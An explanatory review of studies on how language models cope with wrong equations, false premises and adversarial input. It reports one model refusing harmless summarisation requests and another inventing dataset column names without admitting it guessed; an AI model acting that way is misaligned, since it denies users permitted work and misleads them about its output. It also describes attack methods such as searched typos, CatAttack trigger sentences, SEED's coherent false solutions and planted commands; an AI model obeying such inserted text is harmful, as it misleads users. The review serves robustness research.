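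These estimates are rough. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their models, so Aravindan and Kejriwal assumed 500 billion, 1.2 trillion or 2 trillion parameters, depending on whether a model seemed small, medium or large. They argue that errors in these guesses matter little on a logarithmic scale. A larger problem is that the biggest models in the study also tend to be better trained, and the comparison can't separate the effects of size and training.

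The results from Feng and colleagues suggest that training matters a lot. Llama 3B and Llama 11B both lost about 50 points despite their different sizes, and Qwen 72B lost 22 while the larger Llama 90B lost 40. Similarly, in *Fragile Thoughts*, Llama 4 Scout lost five points to wrong results, and Mistral Large, which has about six times as many parameters, lost eight.

### When the error arrives

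von Recum and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on timing, from models that developers had trained specifically to reason at length before answering. They used 600 mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, and inserted disturbances at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the length of each chain of thought. The model continued eight times from there, and counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reached the right answer.

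Early disturbances did more harm, perhaps because the model had little correct work of its own to fall back on at that point. Aravindan and Kejriwal, however, cite earlier research that found errors near the end of a chain especially harmful. Both findings could be true of different models. A model that habitually checks its work can catch a late error by comparing it with everything before it, while one that writes straight through to an answer has no room left to recover. Feng and colleagues found that timing also mattered for repairs, with correct equations helping more when inserted near the start of the reasoning than later.

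Repeated errors had surprisingly little effect on the strongest models. von Recum and colleagues inserted up to five wrong steps, separated by some of the model's own reasoning, and two models with 32 billion parameters still answered correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. They also had one model finish another's disturbed reasoning. When QwQ-32B, one of those two models, took over from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, it was robust on 97.1 per cent of problems. When the smaller model took over from QwQ-32B, it was robust on 67.1 per cent. Whether an error survives seems to depend more on the model that continues the reasoning than on the one that started it.

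After a wrong step, eight of the nine models wrote 9 to 32 per cent more reasoning than they had originally. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, wrote almost five times as much, but it did the same after a harmless step from another model, so the error was probably not the cause. Developers and users pay more and wait longer because of this extra text, even when the model recovers and its final answer is correct.

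Von Recum and colleagues found that accuracy fell most consistently when another model reworded the reasoning so far without changing its meaning or adding an error. The rewording removed many of the hesitations, and the models continued in the same confident style. The share of sentences expressing doubt fell from about 15 per cent before any disturbance to less than 8 per cent after the rewording. Every experiment of this kind should allow for this effect, because a planted error changes the style of a text as well as its truth, and a false solution may mislead a model partly because it is polished.

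von Recum and colleagues suggest that similar disturbances could arise when a model uses tools, since a tool's output enters the reasoning partway through. The comparison is reasonable for garbled or irrelevant output. It is weaker for a wrong number from a calculator, because the inserted errors looked like the model's own thoughts. A model might question its own multiplication but accept the same product from a calculator, which it normally has good reason to trust.

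### False premises outside mathematics

A false premise about the world is harder to check than a wrong value for 8 × 15, because the model has to recall the correct fact and can't work it out. *Mis-prompt* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) divides handling such errors into detecting that the prompt contains one, identifying it, correcting it, and guiding the user towards a better question. In the paper's example, a user writes that Ortegal, a district in Spain, has three municipalities, names one and asks for the other two. Ortegal has four. GPT-4o supplied two names, one of which wasn't in Ortegal. When the prompt told it to look for errors first, it corrected the number and listed the other three municipalities.

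Zeng and colleagues collected nearly 15,000 faulty prompts that GPT-4o had written or adapted. They tested 13 models from 2024 on a tenth of these, mixed with sound questions. They scored four steps by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that falls when a model misses errors or reports ones that aren't there. When not told to look for errors, the models averaged 47.0 for detection and 45.0 for accurate identification, but only 22.6 for accurate correction and 29.4 for guidance. Claude 3.5 had the best overall average, 50.8, and GPT-4o scored 37.0.

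These averages mix errors that matter with errors that mostly don't. GPT-4o scored only 3.9 for identifying spelling, grammar and punctuation mistakes, but a user who asks about "municipalites" usually just wants an answer. For factual errors it scored 71.7 for accurate identification and 41.6 for accurate correction. These scores are much better than its overall average, though it still identified errors more reliably than it corrected them.

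A small model on a phone or laptop may do far worse than these. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple offers to outside developers. They asked it 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that doesn't exist. It declined to answer or challenged the premise in 30.9 per cent of cases. In the other 69.1 per cent it invented an answer and rated its confidence at least 80 out of 100. The rates for three models of similar size were 26.4 per cent for Gemma, 12.7 per cent for Llama and 7.3 per cent for Ministral.

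The differences are too large to be chance, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Apple's model ran on a laptop and answered in a fixed format, while the others ran on a hosted service. The count also covers only confident answers. Apple's model gave an average confidence of almost 99 on factual questions, so almost any answer it invented would be counted, while a rival's invented answer with a confidence of 70 would not. The grading program recognised challenges from a list of phrases and may have missed some that were worded differently.

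Pandey and colleagues also checked whether the model was unwilling to refuse. It wrongly refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 ordinary questions, which fits that explanation, but it also refused 18.4 per cent of harmless requests to summarise a text. The other three models refused none of these requests. A tendency to refuse therefore doesn't protect a model against false premises, because the model may refuse the wrong things.

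Users who had made an honest mistake would have trouble telling the invented answers from correct ones. Pandey and colleagues compared confident right and wrong answers on 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging and stated confidence. A program trained on these features scored 0.55 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### False premises inside work requests

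Larger and newer models usually correct a false claim that stands alone, but they may not correct it when it appears in a routine task. In one example from Chen and colleagues, a user asked about the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the same claim appeared in a request for a literature review passage, the model stated as fact that the car debuted in 2008.

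In the main test, which allowed up to ten versions of the request for each claim, GPT-5.1 let through 89.6 per cent of the claims it could correct in isolation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 let through 31.0 per cent. A separate test in the paper, which combined all the parts of the request, is closer to what one user would meet. In that test, GPT-5.1 stated the false claim as fact in 30.0 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.0 per cent, Grok 4.1 Fast in 50.0 per cent, Gemini 3 Flash in 58.3 per cent and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 60.0 per cent.

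The two tests differ in the same way as one try and many. If a claim has a 4 per cent chance of getting through on each try, its chance of getting through at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>, or about 34 per cent. That is close to the 31.0 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The lower figure is the better guide to the risk from an honest mistake, while the higher one better reflects the risk when somebody can keep rewording the request.

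Chen and colleagues added the parts of the request one at a time. A description of the user and their purpose raised the rate by an average of 0.4 points across six models. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, and a mild instruction to leave out extra comments raised it by 10.1. All the parts together raised it by 32.6. Lack of space doesn't explain the effect of the length limit, because Gemini 3 Flash let through more false claims with a limit of 3,000 words than with one of 50. A limit of any size may signal that the user wants a finished product rather than a discussion.

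Firmer instructions to state the claim without caveats had a much stronger effect, raising the rate for GPT-5.1 from 10.3 to 90.0 per cent. When the wording went further and openly told the model to disregard its safety rules, the rate fell to 38.0 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that such wording triggers refusals the model learned in safety training. If so, an honest user in a hurry who makes what looks like an ordinary office request may get less protection than someone whose request looks like an attack.

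The paper explains this through attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words as it produces the next one. In Qwen3.5-9B's early layers, the false claim received about 0.6 times as much attention when it was part of a work request as it did in isolation. By the middle layers, the model's internal signals for correcting and complying had separated. In the later layers, the claim received more than twice as much attention as it did in isolation, but the model was already set to comply. Chen and colleagues conclude that the task draws attention away from the claim while the model is forming its reply.

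Part of the early fall may come from the longer text, because the model has more words to divide its attention between. This can't explain the later rise, so the fall and rise together are better evidence for their account than the early fall alone. But the evidence comes from one small model, and the differences in attention could be a result of the decision to comply rather than its cause.

Two models were tested on both wrong arithmetic and false claims of this kind. In the study by Aravindan and Kejriwal, Gemini 3 Flash finished 98 of 100 problems correctly after a wrong equation, and DeepSeek-V3.2 finished 92. Yet both stated more than half of the false claims as fact when Chen and colleagues put them in a work request. Good arithmetic evidently doesn't make a model careful with other false statements. A model can also silently ignore 8 × 15 = 110 in a word problem and still answer 50,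 whereas it can't do that with the date of a car's launch when the user has asked for a passage about that launch.

### From planted errors to real ones

None of these experiments can measure how often people make mistakes, because the experimenters chose how often mistakes would appear. Feng and colleagues gave wrong equations with every question in the relevant conditions. A model that lost 12 points on affected questions would lose about 0.6 points overall if 5 per cent of real questions came with an error, as in the invented example of expected harm, and 6 points if 50 per cent did.

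Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus write their 300 false claims and told it to produce more of any category that was running short. Qwen3.5-9B went along with 28.2 per cent of the claims that credited something to the wrong person and 68.4 per cent of those about product versions that don't exist, so its overall rate of 46.0 per cent depends on the mix of categories the researchers chose. As they acknowledge, they don't need a realistic mix to show that the setting changes what a model does, because they compare the same claim in two settings. But an estimate of everyday harm would need to weight each category by how often users make that kind of mistake.

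Intent is missing from these experiments because the model receives only the text. Feng and colleagues describe their equations as the result of oversight or gaps in knowledge, but their instructions to the students who checked the labels describe the same equations as "intentionally injected by a user to mislead". The models received neither description, so swapping them would not have changed any answers. The measured rates can therefore represent either students who make random slips or an attacker who plants a random error. An attacker who tests many equations and keeps those that mislead the model most often would do better, but averages over random errors don't measure by how much.

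## Experiments that search for the most damaging input

To measure what an attacker gains by searching, researchers have to disturb the same questions twice, once at random and once with the most damaging disturbance they can find. *Reasoning Robustness of LLMs to Adversarial Typographical Errors* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) did this with four typing errors that people make: hitting a neighbouring key, doubling a letter, leaving a letter out and adding an extra space. For the random version, a program picked the words and the errors by chance. For the searched version, the program used the model's internals to find influential words, tried a batch of errors on them and kept the most damaging one.

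The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three collections of reasoning questions, with four searched errors in each question.

| Model | Clean text | Random errors | Searched errors | Gap between random and searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.1 | 47.5 | 38.2 | 9.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 45.3 | 45.0 | 37.0 | 8.0 |
| Vicuna 33B | 49.8 | 49.2 | 40.1 | 9.1 |

Random errors cost the models 2.6 points at most, while searched errors cost them between 8 and 12. The last column is the most direct measure of what intent adds, because the models, the questions and the kinds of slip are the same in both conditions. The ratio of the two losses is less useful. It is about 5 for Mistral and 28 for Gemma, mainly because random errors did Gemma almost no harm. (Gan and colleagues print a loss of 6.3 points for Gemma under the search, but the averages in the same table differ by 8.3.)

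The damage grew with the number of errors. On GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, Mistral 7B answered 43.7 per cent of questions correctly with clean text, 38.6 per cent with one error chosen by the search and 19.2 per cent with eight.

This search requires a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so an attacker can run it only on an open model. Gan and colleagues used data-centre hardware and don't state how many candidate errors they tried for each edit. For larger and closed models, they reused the errors they had found for Mistral. This worked well on Vicuna but much less well on GPT-4, which lost an average of 3.5 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on each of the other two collections. They tested GPT-4 on only 100 questions from each collection and did not try random errors on it, so ordinary typing mistakes might have lowered its scores at least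 as much.

The search favoured errors that made the model more likely to reply that it couldn't answer, rather than looking directly for errors that caused wrong answers. A search for wrong answers might do more damage than these figures show, but some of the lost accuracy may be refusals, which a user notices at once. Random slips also only approximate honest ones, because people mistype some words far more often than others and correct many of the slips they see.

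Gan and colleagues don't say who would plant typing errors in another person's question, or why. An attacker would have to alter the question before it reaches the model, as the operator of the homework website could, or write text that other people paste in, such as a worksheet.

An older experiment with whole words found a gap in the same direction. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (2022) covers attacks on BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers used to classify texts. Averaged over six datasets, adding three random words succeeded in 12.4 per cent of cases, and adding three words found by search succeeded in 29.3 per cent. The researchers had run the search on a different model, so the attacker again needed no access to the victim's. However, results for the searched words varied so much that the gap on any one dataset is unreliable.

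### Sentences found on a cheaper model

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for short additions that leave a mathematics problem unchanged but lead models to a wrong answer. Their method, CatAttack, requires no access to any model's internals. The target was DeepSeek R1, which is slow and expensive to query because it reasons at length before answering. So they had GPT-4o write the additions and tested them on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper model from the same developer, for up to 20 rounds per question. They then gave R1 the versions that had misled V3.

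| Stage | Questions | Share of usable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | 2,000 | |
| V3 answered correctly without an addition | 1,618 | 100% |
| V3 answered wrongly within 20 rounds | 574 | 35% |
| R1 also answered wrongly | 114 | 7% |
| R1 made a real error on an unchanged problem | about 55 | 3% |

The last row is an estimate based on the researchers' check of the R1 cases. They found that 60 per cent of the altered problems kept their original meaning, and that R1 answered about 80 per cent of those incorrectly. In the other 40 per cent, the addition had changed the problem, so R1's different answer may have been right.

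The 35 per cent for V3 may be too high as well, because V3 had up to 20 chances to fail on each question during the search. A model that errs by chance on 1.5 per cent of runs will get 26 per cent of unaltered questions wrong at least once in 20 runs. Chance errors tend to fall on the same hard questions, which would lower that figure. But Rajeev and colleagues report no test in which V3 answered the unaltered questions 20 times, so it is unclear how much the search itself contributed to the 35 per cent.

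Rajeev and colleagues don't give a cost in money, but their results imply that the search took about 21,000 to 32,000 rounds in total. It used all 20 rounds on each of the 1,044 questions where it failed and between one and 20 on each of the others. In each round, GPT-4o wrote an addition, V3 answered and a third model judged the answer. That is a lot of queries for one wrong answer, but an attacker has to pay for them only once. From the results, Rajeev and colleagues extracted three sentences that anybody can add to any problem: some general financial advice, a fact about cats and a question that suggests a particular number as the answer. The search relied on an answer key, so their description of the approach as needing no correct answers is true only of using the sentences.

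The headline result comes from a separate test of these three sentences on 225 problems. R1's error rate was 1.5 per cent without an addition and 4.5 per cent when a problem counted as wrong if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer. Rajeev and colleagues call this an increase of more than 300 per cent. The rate tripled, which is an increase of 200 per cent, or three percentage points. That is about ten wrong answers instead of three or four. A news report, The Decoder's *"Cat attack" on reasoning model shows how important context engineering is*, repeats the 300 per cent in a subheading but correctly describes a threefold jump in the text.

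Even the tripling may be due in large part to chance. A problem counts towards the 4.5 per cent if any of three added sentences worked, so R1 had three chances to fail on each problem. If each run had an independent 1.5 per cent chance of going wrong, three runs without any added sentence would produce at least one error on up to 4.4 per cent of problems. Rajeev and colleagues ran each unaltered problem ten times to get their baseline, but they don't make clear whether the baseline allows for the three chances.

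The results for single sentences avoid this difficulty. If the columns follow the order in which the paper introduces the sentences, the suggested number doubled R1's error rate, the financial advice multiplied it by 1.7 and the fact about cats left it unchanged. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the fact about cats multiplied the rate by 1.24. Neither result for the fact about cats supports the claim in Rajeev and colleagues' abstract that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

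The most effective sentence for R1 was somewhat relevant to the problem, since it suggested an answer. That makes it more like the student's wrong equation than a fact about animals. One of the printed examples, which asks for the side of a triangle, shows R1 using the suggestion. R1 correctly answered 61 when given the problem alone. With the suggestion added, it calculated 94, found contradictions when it checked, and finally gave the suggested number because the problem seemed to hint at it.

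The additions also made answers longer, which raises the cost of using the model. R1's answers more than doubled in length in 16.2 per cent of cases, and those of OpenAI's o1 did so in 9.9 per cent. But length also varies between runs, and Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often it doubles when a prompt is repeated without an addition. For o1 and the related o3-mini they report only length, so their results don't establish that the additions made either model less accurate.

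### Faulty steps from a dishonest platform

Peng and colleagues' SEED attack uses no search. An assistant model writes one set of faulty steps for each question, and the dishonest platform passes them to the target model as the start of its solution. One version changes a single step in an otherwise correct beginning. The other supplies the beginning of a coherent solution to a slightly different problem, and that problem's answer. For the baker's problem, this second version might work from 8 trays of 14 rolls and give 42 as the answer. In the main experiments, the planted part made up about 60 per cent of the solution the user sees.

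Peng and colleagues compared both versions with an older method by Lanham and colleagues, who inserted mistakes into chains of thought to test whether models use their written reasoning. Those mistakes are a useful baseline because nobody designed them to be a good attack. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for prompts without worked examples. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, and CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

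| Model | Questions | Plain mistake | One altered step | Coherent false solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 34.5 | 36.0 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 27.2 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | CSQA | 23.0 | 22.3 | 62.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 29.2 | 28.6 | 44.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GSM8K | 22.5 | 23.7 | 41.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | CSQA | 12.2 | 10.1 | 38.4 |

Altering one step to mislead the model worked no better than the plain mistake, with average success rates of 24.7 and 24.8 per cent. The coherent false solution succeeded almost twice as often, averaging 46.9 per cent. A model can find a contradiction by comparing a single wrong step with the correct ones around it, but to find one in a consistent solution to the wrong problem, it has to go back to the question.

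Peng and colleagues tested two other models and a fourth collection of questions, but some of those results appear to contain copying mistakes. The plain-mistake rows for GPT-4o and Mistral repeat Llama's accuracy figures, so they can't serve as a baseline. The coherent false solution succeeded on GPT-4o in 28.6 per cent of cases on MATH and 19.1 per cent on GSM8K, and on Mistral 7B in 72.2 and 80.4 per cent. Mistral had originally solved only about 170 of the 500 MATH questions, and it would probably have missed some of those on a second run even without the false solution.

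Peng and colleagues report higher figures in a second comparison, where they adapted the attack to match earlier ones that tell the model to give its answer before its reasoning. The adapted attack turned 32.6 and 29.5 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, and 77.0 and 86.5 per cent of Mistral's. The instruction to answer first, used alone and without any false statement, turned 24.9 and 21.2 per cent of GPT-4o's correct answers wrong, and 78.3 and 91.2 per cent of Mistral's, which for Mistral is slightly more than the full attack. A model that has to answer first can't use its chain of thought to find the answer, so the higher figures are poor evidence about how models handle errors.

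The case for SEED over simply changing the answer depends on SEED being harder to detect. Acting as the reader, GPT-4o flagged nearly every solution from an earlier attack that changes only the final answer, but about 5 per cent of its own solutions after the coherent false version of SEED. That average includes failed attacks, which leave less to notice. Among successful attacks, it flagged about 15 per cent.

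In a smaller test with human readers, twenty doctoral students in computer science each looked at ten solutions of every kind from each of two collections, for at most ten seconds per solution. They flagged about 97 per cent of the solutions with only a changed answer, 21 per cent of those with a coherent false beginning and 9 per cent of untouched ones. The false beginnings were therefore hard to spot at a glance. But the researchers had asked the students to judge whether the text was coherent, not to calculate anything. Someone who needs the right number of rolls may read more slowly, and she could catch the attack just by noticing that the solution uses 14 rolls when her question gave 15.

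The need for concealment is a good reason not to change only the last line, but the platform could instead show the user the complete solution to the altered problem, which its assistant model already writes to produce the faulty beginning. That solution should look just as coherent, would give a wrong answer every time and would save a query to the target model. SEED is therefore a doubtful model of a dishonest platform. It is more informative about ordinary cases where a model continues someone else's confident, consistent and wrong work, such as a classmate's solution to the wrong exercise.

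### Attackers who plant a command instead

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, planted side tasks such as logic puzzles, each with a command that conflicts with the user's request. The attacker only needs to add text to what the model reads. They picked the puzzles at random and didn't search for damaging ones.

The choice of model affected accuracy far more than the choice of attack. On a set of general-knowledge questions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 89.2 per cent to below 1 per cent, and ordinary planted commands without a puzzle had the same effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 99.0 per cent to between 84.9 and 89.9 per cent, depending on the side task. When the models had to judge which of two answers was better, R1's accuracy fell from 70.5 per cent to 1.2 per cent or less with every side task, while Claude's fell from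 85.0 to 79.9 per cent at worst.

These results concern commands rather than false statements, but they are relevant to what an attacker would choose to do. If a model follows planted commands as readily as R1 does, a person who can plant one has little reason to run thousands of queries looking for a sentence that raises the error rate by a point or two. This fits Apruzzese and colleagues' argument that real attackers prefer the easiest method that works.

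### How far search raises the damage

Searching for the most damaging typing errors raised the loss from at most three points to between 8 and 12. A coherent false solution, which takes design but no search, succeeded about twice as often as a plain mistake. CatAttack's best single sentence added about 1.5 points to R1's error rate. None of these gains is large compared with the damage from ordinary false equations in the study by Feng and colleagues, where eight models lost 12 to about 50 points. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the kind of text an attacker plants matters more than how hard they search.

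None of these studies made the comparison that would settle the matter, which is to try many false statements on each question, keep the most damaging one and compare it with a typical human mistake on the same model. How much damage such a search would add probably depends on how well the model handles ordinary mistakes. Feng and colleagues found that Llama 3.2 11B, when given randomly altered equations, missed 62 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, so a perfect search could add at most 38 points. A search could add much more against a model that rejects nearly every typical mistake. For example, random typing errors barely affected Gemma and Vicuna, but typing errors found by search lowered each model's score by more than eight points.

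In the invented example of expected harm, the number of attempts affected the result more than the success rate did. Search may therefore matter most because it makes further attempts easy. Someone who has found a sentence that works on many problems can put it in front of thousands of users, and other people can copy it without searching themselves.

All the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and no rerun of CatAttack on a model from 2026 appears to have been published. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing language models, notes in its vulnerability database that its entry on CatAttack is based on the original paper and has not been independently verified. Safety News' *Outfox AI with a cat* reports that CatAttack raised the odds of a wrong answer by as much as 700 per cent in tests on models including DeepSeek V3, Qwen 3 and Phi-4. That figure is hard to interpret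 without the starting error rates, since it could describe a rise from 1 per cent to about 7 per cent or from 10 per cent to nearly 50 per cent.

Evidence on newer models is indirect. In *CUE-R* (2026), GPT-5.2 answered 69 of 100 questions correctly with the evidence it had retrieved, 48 when the researchers removed evidence and 49 when they replaced it. Replacing evidence did no more harm than removing it, which suggests that GPT-5.2 lost accuracy more from missing information than from being misled. But the researchers didn't search for the most damaging replacement, so the result describes average performance and not the worst case. The same is true of the tests by Aravindan and Kejriwal, in which some models recovered almost perfectly from crude arithmetic errors.

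The most plausible attacker in these threat models is a person who submits text to an automated grader, because that person writes the text, benefits directly from a wrong grade and may get to try again. Someone who writes a web page or worksheet is also a realistic attacker, but has less control and gets little feedback. The dishonest platform is less plausible because it has easier ways to deceive its users. Someone who plants typing errors needs control over other people's questions similar to the platform's, and achieves a smaller effect.

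A teacher might add CatAttack's most effective sentence to a worksheet to catch pupils who copy answers from a chatbot. If the sentence doubled the model's error rate from 1.5 to 3 per cent, about one more in every 67 copied answers would be wrong. With a model like R1, a planted command would catch nearly all the copied answers and would require no search.

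## How often real users make mistakes

Feng and colleagues call users' false input "prevalent" in real conversations with language models but give no count. They cite two papers about mathematics teaching to show that users may include errors without knowing it. Neither paper measures how often users do this. Other researchers have counted mistakes in real questions and chats, although each group counted something different.

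### The two papers behind the claim

*Math Education with Large Language Models* (Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested how people learn from a model's explanations. Participants practised school-level problems with various kinds of help, then took a test without any. People who saw a model's explanations learned more than people who saw only the correct answers, and the gains were largest for those who tried each problem first. In a second experiment, some explanations contained arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these still learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

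The experimenters chose both the problems and the help, so their results can't show how often learners make mistakes in their own queries. The results are more useful as evidence about harm, because they suggest that a wrong explanation may hurt a learner less than expected.

*AI-Driven Virtual Teacher for Enhanced Educational Efficiency* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the case of the student with the baker's problem. It describes a tutoring system that the education company Squirrel AI runs for primary-school mathematics. Students upload pictures of their rough working, and the company has collected more than 24 million of these drafts. But the system analyses a draft only when the student's answer is wrong.

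The model in this system also receives the correct answer and an explanation of it. Xu and colleagues removed one piece of information at a time and asked an education expert to compare the results. The correct solution mattered most. When it was removed, the expert preferred the full version in 77 per cent of cases. A student who pastes 8 × 15 = 110 into a general chatbot supplies neither the correct answer nor an explanation, so the chatbot has a harder task than this tutor.

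The paper's samples are skewed even more towards errors. For one test, the researchers ranked questions by how often students got them wrong and kept the top 420. Experts approved the system's explanation of the mistake for 78.3 per cent of these. In the learning records of 5,600 students, average accuracy on the topic was between 52 and 62 per cent, depending on whether the student had used the tutor and how well the conversation went. Students evidently make many mistakes in exercises, but the paper doesn't show how many of those mistakes end up in a question to a chatbot.

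The number could be small. Before the company required students to upload their working, only about 5 per cent submitted detailed steps. Four months later, about 60 per cent did. If students who use chatbots are as reluctant to show their work, most of their slips will never reach the model.

The two citations therefore support the claim that users may include errors by accident, but not that these accidents are common or more common than attacks.

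### False premises in questions to other people

The best count of false premises comes from questions that people asked each other. In *CREPE*, Yu, Min and colleagues (2022) labelled 8,466 questions from 2018 and 2019 on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They found a false premise in 2,202 of them, or 26.0 per cent. For example, one person asked how power plants store current, but power plants don't store it.

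The labellers relied on the highest-voted comment to decide whether a question's premise was false. Two people judged each question, and a third settled disagreements. Relying on comments took much less work than researching every question, but it makes the count depend on how the commenter chose to reply. Commenters may answer a question without mentioning its false premise, or they may object to something trivial. One question in the count asks how insects survive the winter when their lives are so short. The comment pointed out that some insects live longer, which is true but doesn't mean that the person was badly misled.

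An earlier study of the same forum found false premises in only 10 per cent of questions, less than half the rate Yu and colleagues found. They explain that the earlier study left out cases where the comment rejected a premise only in part, while they counted those cases. They also estimate that, by their own definition, fewer than 5 per cent of the questions in Natural Questions, a well-known collection of Google searches, have a false premise. They suspect that heavy filtering of that collection removed many such questions.

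The way Yu and colleagues chose questions could have affected the error rate, even though they didn't select for errors. They kept questions and comments with many votes, and dropped questions that were subjective or relied on personal experience, which people often ask chatbots. The forum also attracts people who are puzzled by something, often because they believe something false.

Most chatbot requests are less likely to contain a false premise of this kind. WildChat is a public collection of more than a million conversations with a free chatbot from 2023 and 2024. In a random sample of 1,000 of its prompts, 6.3 per cent asked for facts, 13.6 per cent asked for analysis or an explanation of a decision, and 61.9 per cent asked for help with writing or similar tasks. If 26 per cent of the factual prompts had a false premise and no others did, the share across all prompts would be 1.6 per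 cent. Applying the same rate to the analytical prompts too would raise it to about 5 per cent. These rough estimates leave out false claims in writing requests, which Chen and colleagues found models especially likely to let through.

### Mistakes in chatbot logs

Eltigani, Bin Faisal and colleagues (*WaLLM*, 2025) built a general-purpose chatbot for WhatsApp and studied how its first 96 users behaved. They recruited adults in Pakistan and Sudan and from African communities in the United States, mostly through personal contacts. Of the queries users typed themselves, 9 per cent contained spelling errors.

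The researchers coded 360 queries, a random tenth of those typed in the first three months. But about six people, 6 per cent of the users, wrote 80 per cent of the queries, so the 9 per cent figure mostly describes their spelling. Spelling errors are also the mildest kind of mistake in this comparison. Random typing errors lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points in the models that Gan and colleagues tested.

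Eltigani and colleagues didn't count false premises, but 12 per cent of the queries asked the chatbot to verify something. One user asked whether "they" can put an mRNA vaccine in vegetables. Asking whether a claim is true doesn't assert it, so these queries aren't mistakes even when the claim is false. The queries show that some users check a doubtful belief before relying on it.

About 22 per cent of typed queries, such as a request for a good multivitamin "in my case", needed context they did not contain. The previous exchange supplied it in 63 per cent of these cases, but in 36 per cent there was no relevant earlier conversation. So roughly 8 per cent of all typed queries lacked context that the chatbot had no way to get.

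The closest thing to a count of users' mistakes in coding covers false beliefs about the chatbot itself. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025) searched WildChat for requests that assumed an ability the chatbot lacked, such as opening a web page or running a program. They used a language model to screen 11,429 conversations about Python and told it to flag even doubtful cases. People then read the flagged conversations. After the researchers removed duplicates and text in other languages, 754 conversations remained, of which 450 contained such a request.

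The 60 per cent figure applies only to the 754 conversations that the screening picked for likely errors, not to users in general. The 450 cases are 3.9 per cent of all 11,429 conversations, though the true share could be higher because nobody knows how many cases the screening missed. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, O'Brien and colleagues found misconceptions in 50, or 10 per cent. They were using a longer list of misconceptions, and the people applying it agreed only moderately with each other.

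Some of the requests in the count are not clear mistakes. A user who asks a chatbot to open a link may be testing it. The count also includes 85 conversations in which a user asked for the answer to a calculation. These were counted because a language model isn't a calculator, but models often get such calculations right. The figure is also out of date as a guide to current products, since many assistants can now search the web and run code, which would often make the same requests sensible.

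The conversations are still useful because they show what real mistakes can lead to. One user asked for a program to analyse a weather dataset and gave a link to it. The model couldn't open the link, so it invented names for some of the columns. When the program failed, the model told the user to check that those columns existed, without admitting that it had guessed them. The model explicitly said that it couldn't do something in only about a quarter of the 221 conversations in which users expected internet access. This figure is approximate because O'Brien and colleagues counted these statements by searching for set phrases.

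### Health questions

False premises seem most likely to hurt somebody when the question is about health. *MedRedFlag* (2026) contains 1,103 real questions from patients, in which a language model, working from a physician's reply, identified 1,875 false assumptions. The questions had an average of 1.7 false assumptions and as many as five, whereas laboratory experiments mostly study one error at a time. However, the collection can't show how common false assumptions are in ordinary patients' questions, because it includes only questions in which the physician had redirected a misconception.

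Other collections have similar limits. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) includes real questions with false premises from the social network X, which show that people ask such questions but not how often. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) reports that no leading model corrected more than 30 per cent of the false premises in its questions about cancer, but this doesn't measure how often users make such mistakes.

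*What's Up, Doc?* (2025) analyses about 11,000 real health conversations. It finds that users may unintentionally leave out context and sometimes ask leading questions, which encourage a model to agree with them. Users can do either without saying anything false, but a question such as "could this just be stress?" may still push the model towards the wrong answer.

Nobody appears to have published a count of false statements in a random sample of health, tutoring or coding chats from 2025 or 2026. This gap matters most for mathematics, because most experiments on planted errors use wrong equations or faulty working, and nobody seems to know what share of real mathematical queries contains either.

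### A medical trial in which people left things out

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can go wrong when people consult a capable model. In its trial, 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom read descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden severe headache. They had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a level of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

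When the researchers gave them the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

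Part of the loss happened before the models gave advice. In conversation with participants, the models named a relevant condition in between 65.7 and 73.2 per cent of cases, compared with 94.9 per cent when they were given the full description. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and medical problem. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later.

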